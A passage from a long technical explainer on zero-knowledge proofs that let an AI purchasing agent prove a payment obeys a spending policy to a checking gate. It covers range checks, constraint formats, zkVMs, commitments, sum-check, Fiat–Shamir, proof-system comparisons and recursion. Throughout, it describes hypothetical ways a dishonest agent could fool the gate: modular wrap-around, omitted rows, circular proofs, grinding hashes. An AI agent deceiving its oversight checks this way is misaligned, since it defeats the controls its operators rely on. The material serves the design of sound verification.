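Sums wrap around as well. The items 100, 6 and 7 add up to 113, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. An agent could therefore prove that an invoice containing an item of 100 has a total of 12, unless the equations rule out the 100.

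### Range checks

A limit such as "at most 7" is harder to express in a finite field than an equality. In the field of integers modulo 101, for example, adding 1 to 100 gives 0, so no ordering of the numbers is consistent with addition. Gabbay's 2026 paper defines a range check as a value of 0 or 1 and leaves the compiler to find suitable equations. His 2024 paper gives one solution, which is to list the permitted values as v = 0 or v = 1, and so on up to v = 7. This list becomes a product of eight factors, but a limit of a million would need a million and one factors.

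The usual method is to write the number in binary. To show that v lies between 0 and 7, the prover supplies three bits, b₀, b₁ and b₂, that satisfy

b₀(b₀ − 1) = 0, b₁(b₁ − 1) = 0, b₂(b₂ − 1) = 0

v = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂

Each of the first three equations forces a bit to be 0 or 1. For an item of 5, the bits are 1, 0 and 1. Three bits cannot represent a number above 7, so an item of 9 has no valid bits. A limit of a million needs only about 20 bits.

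If the company lowers its limit to 5, three bits for v are no longer enough, because 6 and 7 also pass. The prover then has to supply three bits for 5 − v as well. For an item of 6, this difference is −1, which is 100 modulo 101 and doesn't fit in three bits.

Using too many bits also breaks the check. Seven bits can represent numbers up to 127, so every number modulo 101 would pass a seven-bit check. The sum must also stay below 101, or it wraps around. Fifteen items of 7 add up to 105, which counts as 4. With a 70-digit prime, no real invoice total comes close to wrapping, but the compiler still needs a maximum item size and a maximum number of lines to rule it out.

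*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) includes a policy that could easily go wrong when turned into equations. An agent has a clearance from 1 to 4, data have a classification from 1 to 4, and the clearance minus the classification must be at least 0. Modulo 101, every number is at least 0. If an agent with clearance 1 asks for data of class 3, the difference of −2 becomes 99, so the compiled policy has to require a difference between 0 and 3. Adapala and Alugubelly list an overflow in the circuit among the remaining risks, but their evaluation could not have revealed one because they simulated the proofs and ran no circuit. Both numbers in this example are also public, so the gate could compare them without a proof.

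### Repairing the rule for "and"

The simplest repair is for the compiler to keep the equations separate instead of adding them together, and for the proof to show that every one equals zero. An error of 10 in one equation and an error of 1 in another then count as two failures and cannot cancel.

A proof system that had to handle thousands of equations one by one would be slow, so it combines them with random weights. It takes a random number r from the field and checks that

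e₁ + r·e₂ + r²·e₃ + … = 0

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors. For errors of 10 and 1, the sum 10 + r is zero only if r is 91. Modulo 101 the agent gets away with it one time in 101, and with a 70-digit prime the chance is negligible. The squares are no longer necessary. The agent must not know r when it fixes its witness, because an agent that knew r = 91 would choose exactly these errors.

Another approach is to build proof systems that work directly on whole numbers. Campanelli and Hall-Andersen construct one in *Fully-Succinct Arguments over the Integers from First Principles*, and give range checks as an example that is extremely simple over the integers. One reason is the theorem that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. No negative number is, so the prover can show that an item of 5 is at most 7 by writing 7 − 5 as 1² + 1² + 0² + 0². The same method would prove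 nothing modulo 101, because an item of 9 would also pass. There, 7 − 9 = −2 is equivalent to 99, which is 9² + 3² + 3² + 0². Fu (2025), in *Inner-Product Commitments Over Integers With Applications to Succinct Arguments*, also notes that range proofs are more efficient to express over the integers and that a suitable translation into a finite field is not always easy to find.

Zinc, introduced by Garreta, Waldner and colleagues (2025), is one of the two systems that Gabbay names as targets for his translation. It can also handle arithmetic with several different moduli in one statement. This helps with policies that involve digital signatures, because a manager's signature may use a different prime from the proof system, and a field-based system must then emulate one arithmetic inside the other. Such emulation is slow and easy to get wrong. *Limber* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces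 9 of 27 critical bugs in a public collection to it.

*Zinc+* (Abdugafarov, Garreta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that translating operations that don't suit the field can make the witness ten or more times larger. Their system, a successor to Zinc, proved seven steps of a standard hash function and most of a signature check in about 41 milliseconds on a laptop. That test ran without zero knowledge, which the company would need to hide its item prices.

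Whole numbers do not remove the need for limits. The items 7, 7 and −2 add up to 12 in ordinary arithmetic too.

### The formats that proof systems accept

A compiler has to deliver its equations in a form that some proof system accepts. The plainest common format is the rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS, in which every equation has the shape

(weighted sum) × (weighted sum) = (weighted sum)

The sums run over a list z that contains the number 1, the statement and the witness. Three matrices A, B and C hold the weights, so the whole system is (Az) ∘ (Bz) = Cz, where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

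For the payment of 12, the list z contains the number 1, the total (12), and nine bits, three for each item. Nine equations, one per bit, have the form b × (b − 1) = 0. The tenth multiplies the weighted sum of all nine bits by 1 and sets the result equal to the total. The items need no entries of their own because each is a weighted sum of its bits. These ten equations cover the policy, and the hash requires additional equations.

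Longer products have to be split into several equations. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) uses the example a²b² + b²c², which can be written as four equations. Three define new entries for a², b² and c², and the fourth multiplies a² + c² by b². According to the survey, converting ordinary program code directly into constraints is often inefficient, so engineers often build the equations from libraries. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, describe how the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash used a library to assemble hashes, signatures and spending rules into an R1CS.

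Plonk-style systems, named after the work of Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*, arrange the calculation in a grid instead. In the basic version each row has three cells, a, b and c, and must satisfy

q₁a + q₂b + q₃c + q₄ab + q₅ = 0

The compiler chooses the weights q₁ to q₅ for each row to make it an addition, a multiplication or something similar. To add up an invoice, it can put the previous total in a, the item in b and the new total in c, with weights that make a + b − c = 0. It then requires c in each row to equal a in the next. These links do the same job as Gabbay's pointers, but the compiler fixes them in advance, whereas Gabbay's prover fills in the pointers and the equations have to check them.

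Comparisons are awkward in a grid of plain additions and multiplications. *Artemis* (2024), a paper on proofs for machine learning, explains that modern systems reduce this overhead with custom gates and lookups. A custom gate is a more elaborate row equation for a common operation, such as one round of a hash. A lookup shows that a value appears somewhere in a given list. The compiler writes the numbers 0 to 7 in a column once, and checking each item then takes one lookup instead of three bits and four equations. A list of all 64-bit amounts would be far too long, so the compiler would split each amount into smaller pieces and look those up.

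Halo2, Gabbay's other target system, has all of these features. He reports that unpublished work already translates his logic for Zinc, and that the translation for Halo2 is still under study. Until a compiler is public, nobody else can test how well the logic translates to these formats.

### Running the policy as a program

A company can also use a zkVM, a proof system for a general processor, to prove that an ordinary program ran correctly without writing policy equations. The company writes its policy as a program that reads the items, hashes them, compares the hash with c, checks the limits and the sum, and outputs "allow" or "refuse". The agent's prover runs this program on the private items and proves that the output was "allow".

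The equations describe the processor, so they are the same for every policy. *State of the Art Report* (2023) surveys verified computation and describes a common design in which the prover records the run as a table, with one column for each time step and one row for each register. The equations relate the columns to each other. For example, if an instruction adds two registers, the next column must contain their sum. A hash of the program usually serves as the policy identifier in the statement.

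A zkVM lets policy authors write and test ordinary code. Its builders handle wrap-around in the field once for all users, but a program's own integers can still wrap around. If a program adds up cents in 32-bit integers, the total returns to zero at about $43 million, and the zkVM will still produce a valid proof of the wrong total.

A zkVM gives the prover extra work. A purpose-built system needs at most ten or so simple equations to compare an item with 7, but a zkVM also has to prove that the processor fetched the right instruction and read the right registers. Gabbay presents his approach as an alternative that needs no machine model, because it turns the logical formula directly into equations. He also cites work that used Lean to verify the equations of one zkVM, Cairo. That sort of effort is easier to justify for a single set of equations that many companies share than for the equations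 of one purchasing policy. A zkVM therefore seems better for rules that are long or change every month, and direct equations for a short rule that a gate applies millions of times.

### Which policies fit

Either route works for any policy that a program can decide with a limited amount of work on the data it receives. Such a policy can check spending limits, sums, dates, signatures and membership of a list of approved suppliers. It can also require two values to differ, as in "the payee is not the agent's owner". To show that two values s and t differ in a finite field, the prover supplies a number v with v × (s − t) = 1, which exists exactly when s − t is not zero.

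A "for all" condition covers only the columns in the table. If the real items are 9, 2 and 1 and the agent leaves out the 9, every remaining item is within the limit. An empty table satisfies every "for all", since a sum with no terms is zero. The commitment and the stated number of lines prevent such omissions for the payment of 12. Similarly, for a rule such as "no earlier invoice has the same number", somebody other than the agent must commit to the complete list of earlier invoices.

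The method for short proofs in Gabbay's 2024 paper is also restricted to formulas with a single "for all" at the outermost level. He suspects this is enough for every practical purpose but has not proved it.

Some policies cover too many cases to list in a table. Suppose an agent wants to deploy a new discount calculator, and the policy allows this only if the calculator never produces a negative price for any order. A single 64-bit amount has about 18 billion billion possible values. The prover can show that the code gave sensible prices on a thousand test orders, but this is little evidence about the rest.

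### A formal proof as the witness

A formal proof can cover all orders at once. It is a finite list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. The proof can therefore serve as the witness. The statement contains the theorem, "this code never produces a negative price", and the relation holds when the witness is a valid proof of that theorem. The certificate then shows that the prover has such a proof, without the gate having to read it.

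This use of logic differs from the one in Gabbay's translation, as he points out in the 2024 paper. His formulas are true or false of a particular finite table, and the equations directly check whether they are true. A formal proof instead shows that a theorem follows from axioms, and the theorem can cover infinitely many cases.

Chen, Moore and colleagues (2025), at the company Pi Squared, turn formal proofs into equations in *A Logic-Programming Approach to Arithmetic Circuit Design*. Since a field contains only numbers, they first give every formula a number. If A is formula 1, then "A implies A" might be formula 2, and a separate entry records that 2 stands for "1 implies 1". Each step of the proof then becomes a small group of equations. A typical rule allows one to conclude "B" from "A implies B" and "A". Its equations check that both premises are in the list of everything the proof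 has concluded.

Lookups alone would accept circular arguments. A dishonest prover could conclude "the code is safe" from "the tests are sufficient", and "the tests are sufficient" from "the code is safe". Both premises appear in the list of conclusions, so both lookups succeed. Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving each conclusion a depth, which must be greater than the depths of its premises. Going round the circle, the depth would have to rise at every step and still return to where it began. In the table for powers, the exponent does the same job, because it falls by one at each pointer. (Modulo 101 a circle of 101 columns would bring the exponent back to its starting value, but with a 70-digit prime no prover could build a table that long.)

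A prover could also cheat by giving one number two meanings. If 2 stood for both "A implies A" and "the code is safe", a proof of the trivial formula would also count as a proof of safety. The system therefore requires each number to have exactly one definition. To enforce this, the prover sorts the list of defined numbers, and the equations check that no two neighbours are equal.

Formal proofs get long quickly. In the company's example, proving "A implies A" takes seven lines to define the formulas and five steps of logic. As a test, the team rebuilt zkUNSAT, a specialised system for proving that a set of logical conditions contradict each other. Their general method took roughly 1.2 to 4.3 times as long. However, zkUNSAT requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages, so an agent couldn't attach a zkUNSAT proof to an action. The team claims that its method is definitely better than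 running a proof checker inside a zkVM, but the presentation includes no measurements to support this. zkPi, a research system, applies the same general idea to proofs written in Lean.

When the witness is a formal proof, the certificate is close to Necula's proof-carrying code, except that the gate no longer needs to receive the proof, and the code can stay hidden behind a commitment. The permitted axioms and rules still have to be part of the relation, where the prover cannot change them. Proof assistants such as Lean let users add their own axioms, and a prover who could add "this code is safe" as an axiom could prove that the code is safe in one step.

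## From equations to a short proof that is quick to check

However a company writes its policy, the compiler produces a table and a list of equations that the table must satisfy. The gate would save no time by checking the equations one by one, so proof systems turn the table's columns into polynomials and the equations for all the rows into a single equation between polynomials. The gate then tests that equation at one random point.

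### Why one point is enough

A non-zero polynomial of degree d is zero at no more than d points of a field. The difference of two different polynomials of degree at most d is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, so the two agree at no more than d points. If the field has p elements and the gate picks one at random, the two polynomials have the same value there with probability at most d/p.

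So a change in a single row changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. The items 5, 4 and 3 give the polynomial a(X) = 6 − X. If the last item were 4, the polynomial would be 6 − X + (X − 1)(X − 2)/2, which agrees with the original at 1 and 2 but differs at the other 99 points modulo 101. Thaler's textbook on these systems, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022), opens with this idea, called fingerprinting, which lets two people compare long files by comparing one value computed from each.

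For the payment of 12, the prover also records the running totals 5, 9 and 12. They fit the polynomial s(X) = (11X − X²)/2, which is 0 at X = 0. (Modulo 101, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which counts as 1.) The rule that each total equals the previous one plus the new item becomes

s(X) − s(X − 1) = a(X)

Suppose the gate picks the point 10. Since s(10) = 5 and s(9) = 9, the left side is −4, and a(10) is also −4. The invoice has no tenth item, so these values aren't amounts of money. They match because the two sides are the same polynomial. The gate must also check that the totals start at 0 and end at 12, so the prover reveals s(0) and s(3).

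### Conditions that hold only in the table

The rule for running totals happens to hold for every X, but most conditions hold only at the rows of the table. For example, the lowest binary digits of 5, 4 and 3 are 1, 0 and 1, which are the values of the polynomial b(X) = (X − 2)² at X = 1, 2 and 3. The condition b(b − 1) = 0 holds at those three points but fails at X = 4, where b = 4 and b(b − 1) = 12.

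To test the rows alone, the prover uses division. A polynomial is zero at 1, 2 and 3 exactly when it is a multiple of

Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)

The prover therefore supplies a quotient q(X), and the gate checks at its random point that the condition equals q(X) × Z(X). For the binary digits, b(b − 1) = (X − 2) × Z(X), so the quotient is X − 2. At X = 10, the left side is 64 × 63 and the right side is 8 × 504. Both equal 4,032.

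Now suppose the prover claims a total of 13. The totals 5, 9 and 13 fit the line 4X + 1, but this line is 1 at X = 0, so revealing s(0) would expose the cheat. A more careful prover adds X(X − 1)(X − 2)/6 to the honest s(X), which gives 0, 5, 9 and 13. The rule for running totals is then wrong by

E(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)/2

This error is 0 in the first two rows and 1 in the third, so it is not a multiple of Z(X), and the prover has to make up a quotient. If the gate allows only a constant quotient c, then E(X) − c × Z(X) is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 3, and the false proof passes the check at no more than 3 of the 101 points. With c = 1, those points are 1, 2 and 54.

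The prover must fix the quotient before it learns the point. If it knew that the gate would pick 10, it could choose c = 65 and pass. The limit on the quotient's degree is also necessary, because a cheating prover could use a quotient of degree 97 to pass at every point except X = 3.

### From 101 to realistic sizes

An error chance of 3 in 101 is far too high for security, but the bound falls quickly as the field grows. A table with about a million rows gives polynomials of degree around 2²⁰, so the error is about 2⁻⁴⁴ in a 64-bit field and about 2⁻²³⁵ in a 255-bit field.

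If a million rows sat at 1, 2, 3 and so on, computing Z at one point would take a million multiplications. *The PLONK Polynomial Interactive Oracle Proof (PIOP)*, a set of lecture slides (Boneh, 2025), describes the usual remedy, which is to place the rows at the powers of a number ω whose k-th power is 1. Modulo 101, for example, the powers of 10 are 1, 10, 100 and 91, and then they repeat, so the product (X − 1)(X − 10)(X − 100)(X − 91) equals X⁴ − 1. For 2²⁰ rows, the gate needs only 20 squarings and one subtraction to compute Z at a point. These points also let the prover use the fast Fourier transform to turn a column into a polynomial in time proportional to d log d.

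Each kind of condition would normally need its own quotient. But the random weights that combine separate equations into one can also combine polynomials, so a single quotient can cover the running totals, the binary digits and all the other conditions.

Plonk must also check the links between cells, such as the rule that row 2 starts from the total at the end of row 1. Suppose cells 1 and 2 must hold the same value. The prover lists each cell's label and value, then makes a second list with the labels swapped. If both cells hold 5, the first list is (1, 5), (2, 5) and the second is (2, 5), (1, 5), so they contain the same pairs. If the cells hold 5 and 6, the first list is (1, 5), (2, 6) and the second is (2, 5), (1, 6), so the pairs differ.

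To compare two lists of pairs regardless of order, the prover combines each pair into one number v using a random weight, then multiplies the terms (r − v) for each list. As polynomials in r, the two products are equal only if the lists contain the same numbers, so comparing them at one random r is enough. Boneh's slides credit this trick to Lipton in 1989. It can also show that a sorted list is a rearrangement of the original, a check that the Pi Squared method for formal proofs requires.

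### Committing to a polynomial

The gate cannot receive the polynomials themselves, because they are as long as the table and would reveal the items. The prover sends commitments instead, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. The prover commits to the polynomial for each column.
2. The gate sends random weights for combining the conditions.
3. The prover commits to the quotient.
4. The gate sends a random point r.
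5. The prover reveals the values that the gate needs at r and at the neighbouring row's point, with a proof that each value comes from the committed polynomial. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment.
6. The gate checks the openings and then checks the combined identity on the revealed values.

A polynomial commitment must therefore fix the hidden data, let the prover open the polynomial at any point, and guarantee that its degree stays within the limit.

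KZG, a scheme from 2010, produces the shortest commitments. Somebody picks a secret number τ, publishes the group elements G, τG, τ²G and so on up to τᵈG, and deletes τ. To commit to a polynomial f of any degree up to d, the prover combines these elements to calculate f(τ)G, which is a single group element. The published list ends at τᵈG, so the prover lacks the elements needed to commit to a polynomial of higher degree.

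Opening a commitment uses division again. Take τ = 7 and G = 1 modulo 101, so that the commitment to s(X) is s(7) = 14. The prover wants to show that s(10) = 5. Since s(X) − 5 is zero at 10, it is a multiple of X − 10, and the quotient is −(X − 1)/2. The prover commits to this quotient, which gives −3. The gate then checks that

14 − 5 = (7 − 10) × (−3)

Both sides equal 9. For a false claim such as s(10) = 6, the division leaves a remainder and the prover has no quotient to commit to.

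In this toy version everyone can see τ. In a real group the gate holds only τG and the commitments, and it uses an operation called a pairing to check a product of two hidden numbers. Anyone who kept a copy of τ from the set-up could open a commitment to any value, so users have to trust that nobody did.

Hash-based commitments need no secret. The prover evaluates the polynomial at a number of points several times its degree and hashes the values into a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it and the top hash is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends the hashes along its path to the top. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) explains that the path's length grows with the logarithm of the number of values, so revealing one value from a list of a million takes about 20 hashes.

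However, a Merkle tree can hold any list, including one that fits no low-degree polynomial. A method called FRI tests the degree by halving it repeatedly. The prover splits f(X) into its even and odd powers, f(X) = g(X²) + X × h(X²), and combines the two parts into g + r × h for a random r. After about 20 rounds, a polynomial of degree one million becomes a constant. The gate checks at random places that the prover derived each list correctly from the previous one.

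A single check catches a bad list only some of the time, so the gate needs many checks. If a bad list passes one check half the time, it passes 80 independent checks with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. Each check adds paths to the proof, which makes hash-based proofs much longer than the others.

Bulletproofs extend the Pedersen commitment to a list of numbers, using a separate public group element for each number. Anyone can generate these elements from a hash, so this method needs no secret either. To open the commitment, the prover repeatedly folds the list in half with a random number, sending two group elements each time, so a list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds. The gate must fold the list of public elements the same way, which requires processing all million of them.

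Each opening, such as a(10) = −4, also leaks information about the private items, and a few openings would reveal all of them. To prevent this, the prover adds a random multiple of Z(X) to a(X). The items at 1, 2 and 3 stay the same because Z is zero there, but the value at 10 is now equally likely to be anything. The prover masks every private column this way, using at least one random coefficient for each point at which it will open that column.

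### Sum-check

Some systems replace the quotient with the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. It proves that the values of a polynomial add up to a stated total, without the gate having to add them.

For the payment of 12, pad the items with a zero and place them at the four corners of a square, so that x and y are each 0 or 1. The polynomial

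f(x, y) = 5 − 2x − y − 2xy

is 5 at (0, 0), 4 at (0, 1), 3 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). The prover commits to f and claims that the four values add up to 12.

1. The prover adds up over y and sends the result, 9 − 6x. The gate checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 9 and 3, add up to 12.
2. The gate picks x = 10 at random, where 9 − 6x is −51. The prover must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = −51.
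3. The prover sends f(10, y) = −15 − 21y. Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −36, which add up to −51.
4. The gate picks y = 7, which gives −162, or 40 modulo 101. The prover opens f at (10, 7), and the gate confirms that the value is 40.

A prover that claims 13 must send a different line in the first step, such as 9 − 5x. Two different lines meet at no more than one point. These two differ at x = 10, so the prover has to defend −41 when the true value is −51, and it faces the same problem in the next round. Over both rounds, the prover gets away with the false claim with probability at most 2 in 101. A table with a million rows takes 20 rounds, each with a few calculations for the gate.

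Gabbay's rule for "for all" also adds the errors over the columns of a table, so sum-check suits it well. In a finite field, each error needs its own random weight before the prover shows that the sum is zero. Gabbay lists multilinear encodings, which are polynomials of the same kind as f, among the techniques a practical compiler would use.

The main benefit is a faster prover. Boneh describes HyperPlonk, a version of Plonk that replaces the division by Z with sum-check, so the prover's work for this step grows only in proportion to the size of the table. Proofs become longer because every round adds a message. Sum-check also gives no privacy by itself, because the 9 in the first step reveals that the first two items add up to 9. Systems that need zero knowledge have to mask these messages as well.

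### Removing the conversation

In all of these protocols the gate supplies random numbers partway through, but an agent that attaches a proof to a payment order sends only one message. The solution is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir devised in 1986 and which Micali's one-message certificates also rely on. The prover calculates each random number itself, as a hash of the statement and everything that it has sent so far. For the payment of 12,

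r = hash(statement, commitments to the columns, commitment to the quotient)

The gate calculates the same hash and rejects the proof if r does not match. A prover cannot adjust its quotient to suit r, because changing the quotient changes the commitment and therefore r. Every field of the statement has to go into the hash, and deployed systems that left some out have allowed forgeries.

The transformation lets a cheating prover test its attempts in private. A gate that picks its own random points receives every failed attempt and can block the agent. With a hash, the prover can try millions of invented quotients and send only one that works. This takes about 34 attempts in the toy example. With an error of 2⁻⁴⁴ it would take about 18 trillion attempts, which a well-equipped attacker could manage, but 2²³⁵ attempts are out of reach.

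Systems with a 64-bit field therefore usually draw r from a larger field built on top of the small one. If the larger field has about 2¹²⁸ elements, the error for a million rows falls to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. A nonce from the gate also helps a little. Because the nonce is part of the statement that gets hashed, the prover cannot begin its search until the nonce arrives, and it has to finish before the time window closes.

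### What an accepted proof guarantees

The gate needs knowledge soundness, which follows in two steps. The commitment scheme guarantees that an extractor could recover the committed polynomials from any prover whose openings pass. The random-point test guarantees that those polynomials satisfy the equations, except with a tiny probability. Their values at the rows then form a complete valid table, which contains the witness. The gate also checks that the public part of the table matches the statement.

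According to Boneh's slides, the polynomial part of Plonk has knowledge soundness as long as 7|C|/p is negligible, where |C| is the number of additions and multiplications in the compiled policy and p is the size of the field. For a million operations and a 255-bit field, 7|C|/p is about 2⁻²³².

This number overstates the security of the whole system, because an attacker can target the commitments instead. On a typical 255-bit elliptic curve, the best known method of breaking them takes around 2¹²⁷ steps. That is far beyond any computer, but the figure is an estimate based on known attacks and, unlike the bound on the roots of a polynomial, has not been proven.

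The guarantee for Plonk with KZG rests on several assumptions:

- Certain problems in the group are infeasible, including finding τ from τG.
- An attacker can make new group elements only by combining ones that it already has.
- Somebody deleted τ.
- The hash function behaves like a random function that nobody can predict.

Hash-based systems need only assumptions about the hash function. In either case, the gate's list of approved settings should leave out any whose soundness error is too large.

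### Choosing a proof system

Proof systems combine a way of testing polynomials with a way of committing to them, and many of the differences between them come from the commitment. Boneh's slides show the same Plonk test with three kinds. With KZG it has short proofs and a trusted set-up. Halo2 uses a commitment of the Bulletproofs type, with no trusted set-up but slow checking. Plonky2 and Plonky3 use FRI. (Some versions of Halo2 use KZG, so the name alone does not settle which properties a system has.)

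| System | Secret set-up | Proof size | Checking time | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | one for each policy | 256 bytes | constant | no |
| Plonk with KZG | one for all policies up to a size limit | about 500 to 770 bytes | constant | no |
| Halo2 | none | grows with the logarithm of the policy's size | grows in proportion to the policy's size | no |
| STARKs | none | about 50 to 100 kilobytes | grows slowly | probably |
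| Bulletproofs | none | grows with the logarithm of the policy's size | grows in proportion to the policy's size | no |

A policy's size here is its number of equations. "Constant" time excludes the time the gate needs to read the statement.

Groth16 is named after the author and year of a 2016 paper by Groth. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* investigated how efficient proofs based on pairings could be, and a Groth16 proof contains only three group elements. The proof is so short partly because the set-up fixes the random point and hides it in the public parameters, so no Fiat–Shamir step is needed. The set-up also builds in the equations of one policy, so a new policy needs a new set-up. If the limit of 7 per item is part of the equations, changing it to 5 means repeating the whole set-up. The company can avoid this by making the limit a public input in the statement.

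Anyone can also turn a Groth16 proof into a different valid proof of the same statement without knowing the witness. A gate that tracked used proofs instead of used nonces would therefore accept the altered proof as new.

Plonk's set-up needs a secret only once, because a single set-up supports any statement up to a size limit (Sefranek, 2023, *How to Simulate PLONK*). Each new policy still needs a verifier key, but the key consists of commitments to the policy's equations and involves no secret, so an auditor can recompute the key from the equations and confirm that the one on the gate's list belongs to the agreed policy.

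*Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) calls a separate set-up for each computation impractical for typical large-scale uses. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) still chooses Groth16, which needs such a set-up, because the parameters built into its equations change only every few years. It uses Bulletproofs for range checks, so an operator can change the limits without a new set-up. A company could divide a purchasing policy in the same way, using Groth16 for the stable parts and Bulletproofs for the spending limits.

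*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) compared three of the systems on a small predicate of 73 constraints, which shows that a hidden location lies within 150 km of a public one. Groth16 produced a 256-byte proof in 0.29 seconds. Plonk's proof was 768 bytes and took 220 milliseconds to check, while the Bulletproofs proof was 1,056 bytes and took about 1.5 seconds to check. For a more accurate version of the predicate with 334 constraints, Plonk's proof stayed at 768 bytes and took 222 milliseconds to check, as expected from a system with constant checking time.

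Sefranek gives half a kilobyte for a Plonk proof, but the exact size depends on whether the software compresses the group elements. The proof contains nine group elements and six field elements, which take 768 bytes in total if the software writes each group element in 64 bytes and 480 bytes if it compresses each one to 32. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025), a survey, puts Plonk proofs at two to five times the size of earlier SNARKs.

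Checking times depend even more on the software. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* reports about 25 milliseconds for Plonk, roughly a ninth of the time Awan and Collomosse measured, and about 8 milliseconds for Groth16.

Bulletproofs are short but not quick to check. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) designed them in *Bulletproofs* to show that a hidden amount lies in a given range. A proof for an n-bit range needs 2 log₂(n) + 9 group and field elements, which comes to 21 elements, or about 670 bytes, for a 64-bit amount. Proving and checking both take time proportional to n. This is acceptable for one hidden amount, where the purpose is privacy, but a gate checking a proof about a million-line invoice would do as much work as reading the invoice, with slower arithmetic. Halo2 has the same weakness when it checks proofs one at a time.

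STARKs combine a table of equations with hash-based commitments. Published comparisons disagree about how quickly their proofs can be checked. *Performance Bottlenecks* and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* both list checking time among STARKs' disadvantages. Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*, ran existing implementations on a consumer ARM computer and found that the STARK proof was faster to check than the Groth16 proof, although Groth16 produced its proofs 68 times faster and they were 123 times smaller. A STARK can be faster to check on a small statement because hashes are quicker to compute than the pairings Groth16 uses, even though a STARK's checking time grows with the statement and Groth16's doesn't. Nainwal and colleagues add that implementation details strongly affect such results, so the 68-fold difference in proving speed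 may be due as much to the two programs as to the two methods.

A large quantum computer could calculate τ from τG, or the hidden link between the two elements of a Pedersen commitment, and then forge proofs in every system in the table except STARKs. STARKs rely on hash functions, and no known quantum attack breaks a good hash function in this way. A proof only has to be sound when the gate checks it, so the company can replace its proof system before such computers arrive. Privacy has to last longer, but Groth16's zero knowledge does not depend on the attacker's computing power, so a future attacker with a quantum computer could learn nothing about the item prices from the proof itself.

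For an ordinary payment service, the difference between a 256-byte proof and a 100-kilobyte one hardly matters, so the choice probably depends on the set-up. Plonk with KZG suits a company that changes its policies often and trusts an existing set-up, and a STARK suits one that wants no secret set-up. Groth16's small proofs are most valuable on a blockchain, where storage and computation are expensive. Of Gabbay's two targets, Zinc is hash-based and needs no trusted set-up, and neither does Halo2, at least with its original commitment scheme.

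### Merging many proofs into one

Checking a succinct proof is a short calculation, so a prover can translate the checking program into equations and prove that the program accepted an earlier proof. Cryptographers call this recursion. Given proofs for two payments, a prover can make a third proof that it holds valid proofs for both. Merging in pairs reduces 1,024 proofs to one in ten rounds.

Recursion also works along a chain of proofs. For a daily spending limit, each proof can show that the latest payment updates the committed total correctly and that the previous proof was valid. The last proof of the day then covers every payment since midnight.

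*Proof-Carrying Data* (Chiesa, 2010), a master's thesis at MIT, developed this idea for data passed between parties who do not trust each other. Each party attaches a proof that its own step obeyed the rules and that the data it received carried a valid proof. Delegation between agents has the same structure. If the purchasing agent hands a task to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third, the final proof can show that no agent in the chain passed on more authority than it had. The gate checks one proof, however long the chain is, and that proof need not reveal which agents took part.

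How much computation recursion takes depends on how well the checking program translates into equations. In a hash-based system with 80 checks of 20 hashes each, the program must calculate at least 1,600 hashes. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* puts the common hash function SHA-256 at about 25,000 constraints per hash, or 40 million in total. Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, needs about 250 per hash, or 400,000 in total. In systems based on elliptic curves, the problem is instead that the checking program calculates in a different field from the equations. Designers of these systems use matched pairs of curves to avoid emulating one field inside the other.

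Recursion also weakens the security argument. An extractor has to recover the outermost proof's witness, which contains another proof, and then repeat the process on that proof. Its running time can multiply at every level, so the formal guarantee covers only a limited depth. The security argument for Fiat–Shamir proofs also treats the hash as a perfectly random function. Such a function has no program, but recursion requires putting the hash's program into the equations. Deployed systems do this anyway, without a complete proof that it is safe.

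Folding is a cheaper way to merge claims, which a system called Nova introduced in 2021. It combines the claims before anyone has proved them. Take the equation b × b = b, which holds when b is 0 or 1, and loosen it to

b × b = u × b + e

An ordinary claim has u = 1 and e = 0. To fold two claims with values b₁ and b₂, the prover commits to the number t = 2b₁b₂ − b₁ − b₂ and then receives a random r. The folded claim has

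b = b₁ + r × b₂, u = 1 + r, e = r × t

For b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, t is −1. If r = 10, then b = 1, u = 11 and e = −10, and the equation holds because 1 = 11 − 10. If b₂ is instead 3, which is not a binary digit, then t = 2, b = 31 and e = 20. The left side is 961 and the right side is 361, so the folded claim is false. A different t could hide the error, but the prover would have to know r to choose it.

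The same calculation works on a whole table of equations at once. Whoever checks the fold can combine the Pedersen commitments without seeing the data. After a thousand folds, a single claim of the original size remains, and the prover makes one full proof for it. Halo, the forerunner of Halo2, similarly postpones the slow part of each check and does it once for a whole series of proofs.

A merged proof replaces many checks with one, but the gate still has to read every payment it will carry out, compare it with the statement and look up its nonce. The gate also cannot release any payment in the batch until the merged proof arrives. If one payment breaks the policy, nobody can honestly prove the whole batch until somebody removes that payment. Merging therefore suits chains of delegation, scheduled batches and later audits better than single payments that have to go out immediately.

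## What proving and checking cost, and when direct checking is better

The prover needs time to make each certificate, and the gate needs time to check it. Published proving times for agent systems range from a few milliseconds for one spending limit to several minutes for a language model's whole run. A gate that can see the data can instead evaluate a short policy itself, usually in microseconds. So for short policies a certificate takes more computation than it saves, and the main reason to use one is privacy.

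### Small policies

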